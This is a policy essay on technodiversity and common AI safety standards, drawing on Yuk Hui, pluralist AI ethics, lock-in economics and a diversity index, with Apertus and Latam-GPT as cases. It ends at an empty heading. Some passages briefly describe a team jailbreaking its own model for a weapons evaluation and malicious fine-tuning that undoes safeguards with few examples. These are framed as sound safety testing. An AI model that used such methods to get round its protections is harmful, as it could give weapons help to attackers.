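# Technodiversity and Common AI Safety Standards

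## What technodiversity and a common safety standard mean

Technodiversity is the existence of several technological traditions that differ in purpose and method, not only in brand or owner. The word also stands for the view, which the philosopher Yuk Hui argues in *For a Planetary Thinking* (2020), that people should create such variety and not merely preserve it. In artificial intelligence (AI), this view exists alongside the view that some safety requirements should bind every system, regardless of its country of origin or design.

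Switzerland and Chile have each led projects to build a large language model, the kind of AI that learns from text and produces it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swiss model of the same name. Its makers, mainly two public universities, trained it on text in 1,811 languages and wrote a charter of Swiss values for it. The Chilean-led model, Latam-GPT, works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and more than 60 institutions are involved, according to IntelliNews in *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Chile may soon have its own AI law too, as *Artificial intelligence* (Deslandes, 2026) reports that a bill is before its Congress. Suppose Kenya also wants its own model, one that is fluent in Swahili and subject to Kenyan law.

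Switzerland, Chile and Kenya all signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, ministers of 27 countries, not including China, and a representative of the European Union recognised a severe risk in any model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They also asked for "socio-cultural and linguistic diversity" in the design of AI. It is an open question whether Switzerland, Chile and Kenya can build AI in three different ways and still hold it to one limit.

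Convergence of systems means that AI systems come to share designs, data, behaviour and errors. Convergence of rules means that states and companies come to apply the same safety requirements. Either can happen without the other. Ten countries could license the same American model and pass ten incompatible laws about it, or they could build ten different systems and hold them all to the same limit on help with weapons.

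Writers on technodiversity sometimes treat variety in technology and variety in regulation as the same thing. *Technodiversity and the global majority*, a white paper from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, rejects one-size-fits-all solutions in both. It gives the example of Chinese and Western medicine, which rest on different ideas of knowledge and might need different AI. That is a fair reason to want different medical systems, but it does not yet justify local limits on AI help with nerve agents. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends variety only in governance, arguing that if many bodies share the work of governing AI, others can carry on when one fails. That argument would hold even if the models themselves were all alike.

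### The layers of an AI system

Two AI systems can be similar in some parts and different in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a system in stages. They first run huge amounts of text, images or sound through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) whenever the network makes mistakes. This pre-training takes weeks or months and produces a base model, from which developers make other models and products. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Last, they turn the result into a usable system by adding a chat window, filters and web access. Such systems can differ at six layers.

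The lowest layer is the chips. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. The Swiss team used up to 4,096, all from the American company Nvidia. Variety at this layer would mean having several families of processor from independent designers and factories, each with its own software, so that a defect in one family or an export ban on it would not stop the others from running.

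AI systems can also differ in their architecture and training method. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input. Apertus is also a transformer. Its developers changed some components and chose a training objective that strongly suppresses word-for-word recall of the training text, but these changes refine an existing approach. A different approach would be a system that doesn't use a transformer, or one that follows hand-written rules instead of learning from examples, as much early AI did.

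National projects differ most visibly in their data and languages. About 40% of the pre-training data for Apertus is in languages other than English. The team also excluded every document whose owner had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, even if others had collected the text years before. The developers of Latam-GPT used court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. But a copy of the model card from CENIA, the Chilean centre that coordinates the project, shows that they used this data to further train Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from the American company Meta. Local texts would add more diversity if they were included from the start of pre-training.

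Trained values are another layer. Fine-tuning teaches a model what to refuse, how to handle a quarrel and whose judgement to defer to. Under the eleven-article Swiss charter, the model should build consensus rather than promote winner-take-all outcomes, and it should prefer local and decentralised solutions. To train Apertus on controversial topics, Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had it score candidate answers from 1 to 9 for adherence, and used the scores to train Apertus. Any quirk in how the Chinese model applied the charter may therefore have passed into the Swiss one. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, ties models even more closely, because the new model can take over the old one's habits along with its skills. Full variety at this layer would mean that models from different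 societies disagree where the societies do, and that each society has its own means of checking.

Ownership matters because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which mostly restricts the field to large companies. A more varied field would also include universities, public bodies and cooperatives. Open-weight models help make this affordable, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. A country that cannot pay for pre-training can therefore start from an existing model, as the Latam-GPT project did with one of Meta's, though Meta's licence still governs what people may do with the result. Apertus is more open than most open-weight models because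 its team also released the training code and data-preparation scripts.

The outermost layer is law, which settles what data a developer may collect, whom an injured user can sue and which uses a state forbids. Laws naturally vary because each parliament writes its own, but large markets push developers toward common rules. Although Switzerland is not in the EU, the Swiss team chose its data so that Apertus would comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act.

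AI varies more by country of origin than by method. By the definition above, Apertus and Latam-GPT are partial cases of technodiversity. Both differ from the commercial mainstream in ownership and language, and Apertus also differs in its declared values, but neither differs in architecture.

### The parts of a safety standard

Bodies that write technical standards define "standard" narrowly. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, quote the definition from two of the largest, the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC): a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A common safety standard is broader. It is any safety requirement that applies to AI systems whatever their country of origin or design,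 whether it appears in a statute, a treaty or a technical document. A complete one consists of a risk, a limit, a test, proof of compliance and a sanction.

The Seoul statement supplies the first part by naming the risk. It offers only a plan for setting the limit, because the ministers still had to identify the thresholds. The phrase "meaningfully assist" is too vague for an engineer to work with, because it could include a model that saves a trained chemist a week, or only one that guides a beginner through the whole process.

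The test is a safety evaluation, which checks for harmful things a model can do or tends to do. The Swiss team ran one for weapons. Because anyone can alter an open-weight model, the team could not rely on the refusals it had trained into Apertus. It therefore jailbroke the model, or got around those refusals, and asked for instructions for weapons that a person could make at home. Some answers named ingredients that would worry a member of the public, but the testers judged that none was complete and specific enough to be more useful than other sources people can reach quickly. The team was in effect applying a limit, though it did not present it as one, that a model should give no more help than a person could soon find elsewhere.

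Other testers might also ask for tests of malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker goes beyond a jailbreak and trains the model to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that researchers have undone protections against harmful fine-tuning with fewer than 100 training examples.

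A test's result can also depend on the language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried an automatic harm detector from the American company OpenAI on a short dialogue in which one speaker threatens to beat up another. The detector did not flag the Portuguese original. When Apertus translated the threat into English, the violence score rose by 0.9. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the same test can be stricter in one language than in another.

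Proof of compliance is whatever convinces an outsider that the developer ran the test and that the system passed. It can be a certificate, an inspector's report or access for independent testers. For the Apertus weapons test, the proof is the team's own technical report, and the developer chose the limit, ran the trial and graded the result. The Seoul statement refers to "credible external evaluations", which would be stronger proof.

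A sanction is the consequence for a developer who fails or refuses to comply. The Seoul statement has none, and many technical standards have none of their own. Roberts and Ziosi describe how outside pressure can lead companies to follow them anyway. A government can cite a standard in legislation, making a voluntary standard legally binding. In the EU, a company that follows the standards of the European standards organisations will be presumed to conform to the AI Act. Customers can insist on a certificate. World Trade Organization rules encourage states to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. Without such pressure, companies have little reason to adopt standards. The 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described low adoption of international AI standards, with a few exceptions such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

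### Design, process and performance rules

A standard can state its requirement in three ways, and the choice decides how much room it leaves for variety.

A design rule requires developers to build a system in a stated way. For example, a law might require every developer to remove texts about biological hazards from the pre-training data. Some evidence suggests this would help. The Singapore document cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which such filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to learning dangerous skills through later fine-tuning than the usual protections applied after pre-training. An inspector could check compliance by looking at the data. But the rule assumes that a system learns from a large body of text, so it would barely apply to other kinds of system, and it would push developers towards one method even where another was as safe.

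A process rule requires developers to follow stated steps. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing risks from AI, would become a process rule if a state made it compulsory. A Swiss university and a Kenyan ministry could carry out the same risk assessment on quite different AI systems. But a developer can complete every step carefully and still release a dangerous system.

A performance rule requires a system to meet a stated result in a test, however its makers built it. For example, a rule might say that no model may give a beginner more help towards a biological weapon than public sources already do. Of the three, this kind of rule interferes least with developers' methods, and it comes closest to what the ministers in Seoul had in mind. But if the test works only in English, or only on models that answer in sentences, the rule favours one kind of system even though its wording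 is neutral.

### Two arguments about variety and safety

The argument for variety is that nobody knows which way of building AI will turn out safest, so a society that runs all its hospitals, banks and ministries on one system, or on near copies of it, is relying on a guess. Such dependence is called a monoculture, and a single flaw in it can affect every user on the same day. Systems with different data and methods should fail on different cases, so that one can detect another's mistake or replace it when it fails. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) adds that technologies serving the same purpose can coexist, but market forces work against this, and private firms have less reason than others to maintain the alternatives. On this view, a common standard is welcome only if it does not make the systems alike.

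The argument against technodiversity is that it makes safety harder to ensure. Each additional kind of system needs suitable tests and inspectors who understand its method and read its language, and such people are scarce. Each additional developer is another that may cut corners. If the rules differ too, a developer can move to the country with the weakest ones, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Variety limits the damage when the danger is that many systems fail together, but not when one failure is enough. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will provide it, even if nineteen others refuse.

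## The philosophical case for many technological paths

Yuk Hui, a philosopher who first studied computer engineering, begins his case for technodiversity by asking whether technology is a single thing that some peoples have more of than others, or whether there are several kinds. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) presents this question as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for two contradictory statements that each seem to have good reasons behind them.

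The thesis is that technology is the same everywhere because it grows out of the human body. People in every society extend their hands with tools and store memories outside their heads. Hui, in *The Question Concerning Technology In China*, discusses a version of this from the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. The wheel is a tendency, while whether it has spokes is a fact that depends on local accidents. On this view, cultures differ in the details but move along one line of development.

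The antithesis is that what people make and decline to make depends on their cosmology, their picture of how the world is ordered and where humans belong in it. Since there are many cosmologies, there must be many technologies.

Hui accepts that toolmaking is a universal human activity but denies that all peoples have understood it in the same way. Part of his evidence is mythology. In the Greek story, Prometheus steals fire from the gods, so humans owe their skills to a revolt. The Chinese story involves no theft or revolt. The tribal leader Shennong invents farming and medicine, and risks poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to learn which are edible.

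Myths show how people thought about making things, but they are weak evidence that the things themselves worked differently. Polynesian navigation, which Hui mentions only briefly, is a better example. Sailors found their way among a thousand islands without any modern equipment, so there was more than one workable way to navigate.

### Dao, qi and the butcher's knife

Hui calls technology in this wider sense cosmotechnics, which he defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". His main example comes from two old Chinese categories: dao, the way or order that runs through all things, and qi, a tool or utensil. (The qi of Chinese medicine, meaning energy, is a different word, which Hui spells ch'i.) He argues that Chinese thinkers repeatedly tried to hold dao and qi together, so that using a tool well also meant living rightly.

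To illustrate this, he retells a story about the butcher Pao Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendon and needs one every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it is still sharp. He credits this to having learned the dao of the ox, not to the blade or even his skill. He guides the knife into the gaps between the joints and slows down when he meets a difficulty. The duke listening to him says that he now knows how to live.

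A sceptic could reply that good butchers in any country cut at the joints, as the thesis would predict. But the story does show a different idea of improvement. Pao Ding responds to the wear on knives by changing how he cuts, whereas an engineer might design a harder blade. Hui warns that this is only one example from antiquity, and that what he has written is not yet enough for a programme.

Hui's historical argument is stronger. After Britain defeated China in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, Chinese reformers tried to import Western technology as a set of tools without changing Chinese thought. Hui argues that this failed because the technology changed how people lived and thought. If he is right, a country can't make a foreign technology its own just by adding local content. That would be a problem for Latam-GPT, whose developers trained a base model from Meta on Latin American texts.

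### Why Hui puts technology first

Hui claims that biodiversity and noodiversity (diversity of thought) both depend on technodiversity, because people who have only one kind of technology have only one way of dealing with the living world.

In *I don't think we can get a fairer world by collecting more data*, an interview with the Basque magazine Argia, he uses pesticides to explain the mechanism. Farmers in different places once handled pests in their own ways. Then pesticides became the single answer, regardless of their effects on a particular environment, and many species disappeared. He concludes that protecting birds also requires asking what technology people use on the land.

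The example shows that a harmful technology does more damage when everybody adopts it, but not that variety is protective in itself, because a hundred different local poisons could kill just as many birds. Variety helps if some of the alternatives are safer and people can still find them when the dominant method goes wrong.

Hui defends diversity of thought against the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected technology to envelop the Earth and join human minds in a single "super brain". Hui thinks Teilhard mistook the spread of one Western worldview for universal love. He objects similarly to the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, a 2020 interview, he opposes the unified global system that he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and wants people to "fragment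 the world according to difference" instead.

This argument is about which future to pursue, and it leaves open whether machines could become that intelligent. It also has a practical difficulty, because if one company or state did build such a system, communities that had chosen other paths would have to live with the results.

### Rival AI industries are not yet technodiversity

Hui calls for a framework rooted in Chinese thought for what the West has called progress, which is different from supporting national AI. In the 2020 interview, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, remarked that the main signs of a Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui replied that better algorithms for China's social credit system and better 5G networks would both contribute to "the mono-technological culture of the present".

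A Chinese model that competes with an American one on the same tests, for the same customers, doesn't meet this standard. Nor does a state's bid to lead in AI to replace America. Hui says that a new world politics must not be the old geopolitics with China or Russia in the lead. He doesn't give a design for an AI system that would meet the standard, and he concedes that talk of "Daoist robots" sounds exotic. He uses such phrases to invite readers to consider how non-European thought could change the course of technology.

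Hui does not ask each nation to return to its roots. He blames diplomacy driven by national interest for the denial of ecological crises and the spread of pandemics, and says that planetary thinking must go beyond the nation-state. In his 2017 essay, he distinguishes his project from that of traditionalists such as the Russian writer Aleksandr Dugin. *On the Persistence of the Non-modern* also criticises attempts to find "alternative modernities" for particular nations or regions.

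This is why Hui insists that diversity must be created. A museum can preserve an old tool, but the tool will no longer shape how anyone lives. Hui wants people to start from their traditions and invent things that serve the place they live in, and he wants new design practices in everything from farming to industrial production.

Hui calls the politics that would support this "epistemological diplomacy". People from different traditions of knowledge would work out what technology is for, rather than bargain over national interests as ordinary diplomats do. He expects scholars and intellectuals, not governments, to begin this work. Universities would have to stop serving mainly to train talent for the technology industry. Such exchanges could produce ideas that no treaty negotiation would. But scholars cannot bind a company or inspect a data centre, so governments would still have to enforce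 any limit they agreed on.

### Alignment and peace in *Kant Machine*

Hui's book *Kant Machine* (2026) brings his philosophy closer to AI safety. In it, he asks what counts as an intelligent machine, whether a machine can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, describes how Hui sets a "Kant test" beside the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test by imitating human conversation, but to pass the Kant test it would have to give itself a moral law and act on it freely, which Hui thinks current systems cannot do.

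Yuk Hui thinks the debate about alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, starts from the wrong question. He has two reasons, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, which summarises a July 2026 interview. Norms differ between cultures and even within one country, and a machine has no moral autonomy because it always follows rules that somebody else has imposed on it. He concludes that people cannot hand over judgement to machines, whether these are weapons that select targets or chatbots that flatter their users.

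His second reason doesn't make alignment pointless. A machine that cannot write its own moral law may still keep to a limit that people set, even without understanding the reason for it. His first reason is harder to answer, because someone has to decide whose norms the machine will follow.

The cultural theorist Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) published a reply to the book in *The Thinking Machine* on 31 July. He mainly objects to Hui's use of recursion, in which the result of one step feeds into the next. Hui uses recursion to connect early automata, self-regulating machines and today's neural networks, but Lee thinks the connection is too weak. For example, training and writing both build on earlier results, but only training changes a model's parameters. When the model writes, it just predicts each new piece of text from the text so far.

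Lee also discusses a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple on-off devices. They showed that a network with loops can behave as if it remembers, because past activity affects what it does next. But this doesn't explain how remembering arises in a living creature. Similarly, Lee argues, a system can repeatedly check its output against a standard without becoming the author of that standard. He thinks Hui is too quick to infer autonomy from complexity. But the two seem closer on present-day machines than this suggests, since Hui also says that the machines' rules come from someone else.

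Lee's most useful point for a common safety standard is that if a machine's objectives come from outside, the important question is who has the power to set them and who holds those people to account. Lee calls alignment "a political organization of conduct". He also warns that appeals to national or cultural values can treat divided communities as if they were uniform. The charter of Swiss values behind Apertus runs this risk. Swiss citizens vote against one another in referendums several times a year, and a charter that favours consensus sides with those who like compromise over those who would rather win. A national model can thus add to the variety of models worldwide while hiding disagreement within its own country.

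Lee finds the book's treatment of peace more persuasive. Hui argues that people have to keep remaking peace through negotiation, law, trade and hospitality, and may have to revise its principles as they go. He rejects the idea of a superintelligence that calculates peace for the planet from above. Lee adds that Hui's "algorithm" is only a philosophical picture, because Hui specifies no states, no rules for moving between them and no test for when the process has succeeded. Roome quotes Hui as writing that "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable", which leaves room for rivals to share rules while they continue to disagree.

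Roome's own criticism is that moral reasoning in the book happens almost entirely inside one mind. Writing from practical theology, he thinks people learn judgement slowly, among others and under the pressure of real situations. He worries less about a machine becoming conscious than about a tired chaplain or teacher letting a fluent system do the hard moral thinking. Hui's neglect of the social side of moral reasoning is odd, given how much his earlier work has to do with shared ways of life.

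### Pluralism without cosmology

One can want many kinds of AI without accepting Hui's claims about the cosmos. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the purpose of the technology. It describes a dominant vision in which large autonomous systems outperform humans in more and more fields. The paper argues that intelligence is social and relational, and that the dominant vision misunderstands this and leads developers to measure how well a machine replicates a human instead of how much it helps people work together. It also predicts that this vision will concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite.

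Siddarth and colleagues want researchers and funders to support a range of approaches that extend human cooperation. They cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, which they place in a tradition that includes the personal computer and the internet. Hui might well count most of these as products of the same modern technology. Their proposal is easier to act on than his, because a funding agency can support a tool for public deliberation without first reconstructing a cosmology. Variety in their sense also need not follow national borders, since two laboratories in one city could differ in purpose more than two on different continents.

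"How AI Fails Us" (2021) calls the dominant vision of AI "unproductive" as well as dangerous. The claim that it is unproductive is much less convincing now, because general-purpose models have become far more capable since the paper appeared. The worry about power doesn't depend on that claim, since a technology that works well may concentrate power faster than one that fails.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for pluralism on the basis of moral disagreement. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind but writing in a personal capacity, rejects what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. They find this assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004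 proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together for longer.

Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom of moral convergence to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Geometers who replaced that assumption got different geometries, each consistent, and the geometry that works on a flat page gives wrong results on a sphere. Similarly, they think a theory of AI safety can do without moral convergence and may suit real societies better. Their evidence is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to make a safety plan depend on people agreeing in time, though it doesn't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people reasoning under ideal conditions.

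Their alternative image is a patchwork quilt, borrowed from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities are the patches, and conventions, courts and legislatures are the stitches. People who disagree about almost everything can still obey the same traffic laws. Some accept a rule because they respect the process that made it, others because the state enforces it or because it suits them.

Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles from this. Systems should have information about the setting they operate in. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI they use, within the wider society's constraints. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Several overlapping bodies, from users and app developers to regulators, should have authority over them. They give the example of a joke that might be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one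 that gives technical support. They argue that a single system for every setting ends up bland because its designers have to plan for the least forgiving setting.

For safety purposes, the weakest part of their argument is its treatment of facts. They prefer not to assume that people will converge on any kind of question, and they say that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as other norms. But whether a set of instructions produces a working nerve agent does not depend on the reader's culture. They do allow that better information can settle some disagreements, and a weapons test relies on at least that being true.

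### What the argument gives a regulator

ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, tried to turn Hui's philosophy into policy while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. It expected the Act to influence laws worldwide and pointed to a 2023 Brazilian bill that already followed the European method of sorting AI uses by risk. ITS Rio advises regulators to consider technodiversity when they draft and apply such rules. It wants them to see intelligence as more than calculation, draw on indigenous and other non-modern knowledge, and stop treating a universal superintelligence as the goal. It also calls for a global alliance to promote these ideas.

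The white paper's most concrete example, from Hui, is a social network that people join as groups instead of as individuals. This would change the product's structure, whereas most social media regulation tries to improve the existing one. The white paper also cites Domenico Fiormonte, who says technodiversity can include a community's choice to refuse a technology it finds invasive or harmful.

In its white paper, ITS Rio proposes no threshold, test or way to tell whether a law has made AI more diverse, so a legislator who accepted all of this advice would still not know which clause to change. Officials could use the advice as a modest check on drafting, by asking whether a definition or reporting duty makes sense for only one kind of system and whether it would shut out a cooperative or a university. ITS Rio also wants to move the debate away from an "apocalyptic discourse" about the singularity.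 But the case for limiting AI help with biological weapons doesn't depend on believing in the singularity, and ITS Rio offers no argument against such a limit.

Hui's concept has a deeper problem as a source of safety criteria. By his account, modern Western technology is also a cosmotechnics, one in which people treat nature as a stock to exploit. So an inspector who knew which cosmotechnics a system expressed would know something about its origins, but not whether it was safe. Leibo and colleagues' idea of appropriateness is easier to apply to manners than to catastrophic risks, where a community's approval would not be enough.

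### Room for a shared minimum

These arguments allow for a shared minimum standard, though some passages seem at first to conflict with one. When Hui asks people to fragment the world, he is opposing the idea that all technology should develop toward the same end. People can develop technology in many ways and still agree to rule one out. He told Argia that cosmologies contain limits, such as a rule against catching small fish, and can lead people to conclude that some things should not be developed. Two communities might therefore refuse the same technology for different reasons. Hui himself rejects letting weapons choose their targets, a limit he doesn't confine to one culture.

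Leibo and colleagues leave even more room for common standards. They say that living together often depends on shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as agreements that people made and must defend, not as timeless truths, but an inspector can enforce them either way.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that supposedly neutral principles carry the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Even "prevent human extinction" becomes contentious once people have to decide what sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them, and some cultures place sacred values above survival. This is a reason to keep the minimum common standards narrow. States that cannot agree on a good future for humanity may still agree that no chatbot should teach a beginner to spread a disease.

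The form of the rule can also cause problems. Hui fears that digital systems are pushing every society toward "intensive quantification and control", and a safety test with a numerical pass mark could be part of that. The objection has some force when a score stands in for a moral judgement, such as how respectful an answer is, but less when testers are checking whether a set of instructions would work.

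Pluralists also have a reason to want a common limit. Leibo and colleagues warn against any one patch growing so dominant that it threatens the whole quilt, and an engineered pandemic could destroy many patches at once. They also recognise that some developers will benefit from the safety others provide while avoiding the costly standards themselves. Communities that want to keep their own technological paths therefore need some way to stop a neighbour's system from closing those paths off.

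The pluralists can fairly demand a part in writing the limit. If Switzerland, Chile and Kenya negotiated a ban on AI help with biological weapons, each could defend it at home for its own reasons. Copying the same ban from a foreign statute might be just as safe, but it would give people in all three countries better grounds to resent it.

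## Why AI systems become alike, and how alike they are

People who want to develop AI along their own path must do so in a market where there is often an advantage to choosing what others already use. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how one technology can take over such a market even when half of its users would have preferred another. His model assumes increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each new user as more people use it.

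### How one technology can win by accident

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. A suits half of them better and B suits the other half. On arrival, each adopter picks the technology that benefits them more, given how well it suits them and how many people already use it.

Suppose two technologies, A and B, are each worth 10 points to an adopter they suit and 7 points to one they don't, plus one point for every earlier adopter of the same technology. The first eight arrivals prefer A, B, A, A, B, A, A and A. All eight take the technology that suits them, so A has six users and B has two. The ninth arrival prefers B, but B would give her 10 + 2 = 12 points and A would give her 7 + 6 = 13, so she takes A. Each new user of A widens the gap, so nobody takes B again.

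With these numbers, A or B wins once it leads by four, which takes sixteen arrivals on average. Each is equally likely to win, so the winner depends only on who happened to arrive early.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Arthur describes a case in which all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains a tenth of a point with each adoption, while B starts at 4 points but gains three tenths. With a hundred users each, B would be worth 34 points to the next user and A only 20. But the first adopter chooses A, and everyone who follows has even more reason to do the same. A government could pay people to use B until B was worth more than A to the next user. It would have to pay 21 people if it started before anyone had adopted A, and 54 if it waited until A had a hundred users.

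Increasing returns are easy to find in AI. A laboratory in Nairobi that builds a transformer can use free software, published training recipes and engineers who already know the design. If it builds something else, it has to write much of the software itself. A design that won on merit would have gathered the same advantages, so they don't prove that the transformer won by luck.

AI research showed signs of narrowing before chatbots became popular. *A narrowing of AI research?*, the 2020 study of AI preprints, found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied but more influential than purely academic research, and it leaned towards methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

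### Chips, data, tests and teachers

Computing power is expensive, so developers usually choose a design that has worked before. Their choice of chips is also limited. Most train on Nvidia's processors and have written their code for Nvidia's software. Google designs its own chips but, like Nvidia, relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. These chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. A method that needs a different kind of calculation may look slow and expensive only because nobody makes a chip for it.

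Developers also train on much of the same text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away, and developers around the world filter them into training sets. Even Apertus, despite its many languages, got most of its web text this way. Some of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, so a new model can learn from older ones without its developers intending it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests shared data and contamination by AI-written text as possible reasons why models from different companies answer alike, but doesn't test either one.

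Shared benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, also push AI systems to become more alike. A team that wants to climb a leaderboard tries many changes and keeps the ones that raise its score. Two teams that start with different ideas but chase the same score will tend to keep similar changes, and neither can raise its score by improving a skill that the benchmark doesn't test. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from that of shared data, and the studies of model similarity below don't isolate it.

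The most direct way AI systems become alike is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its own reasoning model, R1, to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and of Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

A student model may benefit most from a teacher unlike it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the teachers), using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students improved more on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. If such training also makes the student more like its teacher, developers who copy from one another are reducing the differences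 that made copying useful.

### What keeps systems apart

In Arthur's model, adopters respond only to payoffs and never organise against the winning technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises recent scenarios of AI catastrophe for a similar omission, since each change in them reinforces the next and no one pushes back. He lists both lock-in and divergence between political regimes as processes that could alter the course of AI.

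American export controls, for example, have led to more variety in AI chips but not in model designs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. In 2025 Huawei described how it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors. Pangu is still a transformer of much the same type as DeepSeek's models.

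Local developers have an opportunity in languages other than English, since a model trained mainly on English may serve speakers of Burmese or Quechua badly. State funding changes the payoffs directly, as in Arthur's example of a government that pays early adopters. Public institutions may also have different aims from companies. The Swiss universities behind Apertus could publish their data recipe, while a company might fear that doing so would help its rivals.

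None of this guarantees an independent system. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 to serve Southeast Asian languages. It later switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, which were improving faster than a small programme could match. This choice resembles that of Arthur's ninth adopter.

| Model | Base model | Local contribution | Chips used to pre-train the base |
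|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | Its own | Text in 1,811 languages, a charter of Swiss values | Nvidia |
| Latam-GPT (Chile and partners, 2026) | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | Latin American court, library and school texts | Nvidia |
| SEA-LION v4, Gemma edition (Singapore, 2025) | Google's Gemma 3 27B | Training in Southeast Asian languages | Google's own |

Only Apertus has a base model of its own. The Latin American and Singaporean projects may serve their users better than an unmodified American model, but they could also inherit any flaw in the American base model. AI Singapore also offers an edition of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. That edition and the American-based one might differ more than two models from different countries that share a base.

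### A measure of variety

Counting models or flags would therefore be misleading. Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, proposed a better measure in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (2007). He argued that diversity depends on how many options there are, how evenly people use them and how different they are from one another. His index combines all three:

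D = Σ dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ, summed over all pairs of different options i and j.

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two options, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 for identical options to 1 for completely different ones. The sum counts each pair in both orders. One can read D as the average distance between the systems of two users picked at random, where the distance is zero if both use the same system.

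If four models each have a quarter of the market, there are 12 ordered pairs, each with a weight of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. If every distance is 0.9, the index is 12 × 0.9 ÷ 16 = 0.675. If all four are near copies at a distance of 0.1, it is 12 × 0.1 ÷ 16 = 0.075. Eight such near copies with equal shares would raise the index only to about 0.088, and adding more could never raise it above 0.1.

Replacing one of the four near copies with a model at a distance of 0.9 from the other three raises the index much more, to 0.375. But the effect also depends on how many people use the new model. Four very different models with equal shares have an index of 0.675, which drops to 0.243 if the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. A government that pays for a distinctive national model therefore adds very little diversity in Stirling's sense if its ministries keep using a foreign one.

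The formula doesn't include a way to measure distance. Apertus and Latam-GPT are close together if distance is based on chips, but much further apart if it is based on training data. Whether two models make the same mistakes may matter most to a hospital or a bank, and researchers have begun to measure this.

### Models often make the same mistakes

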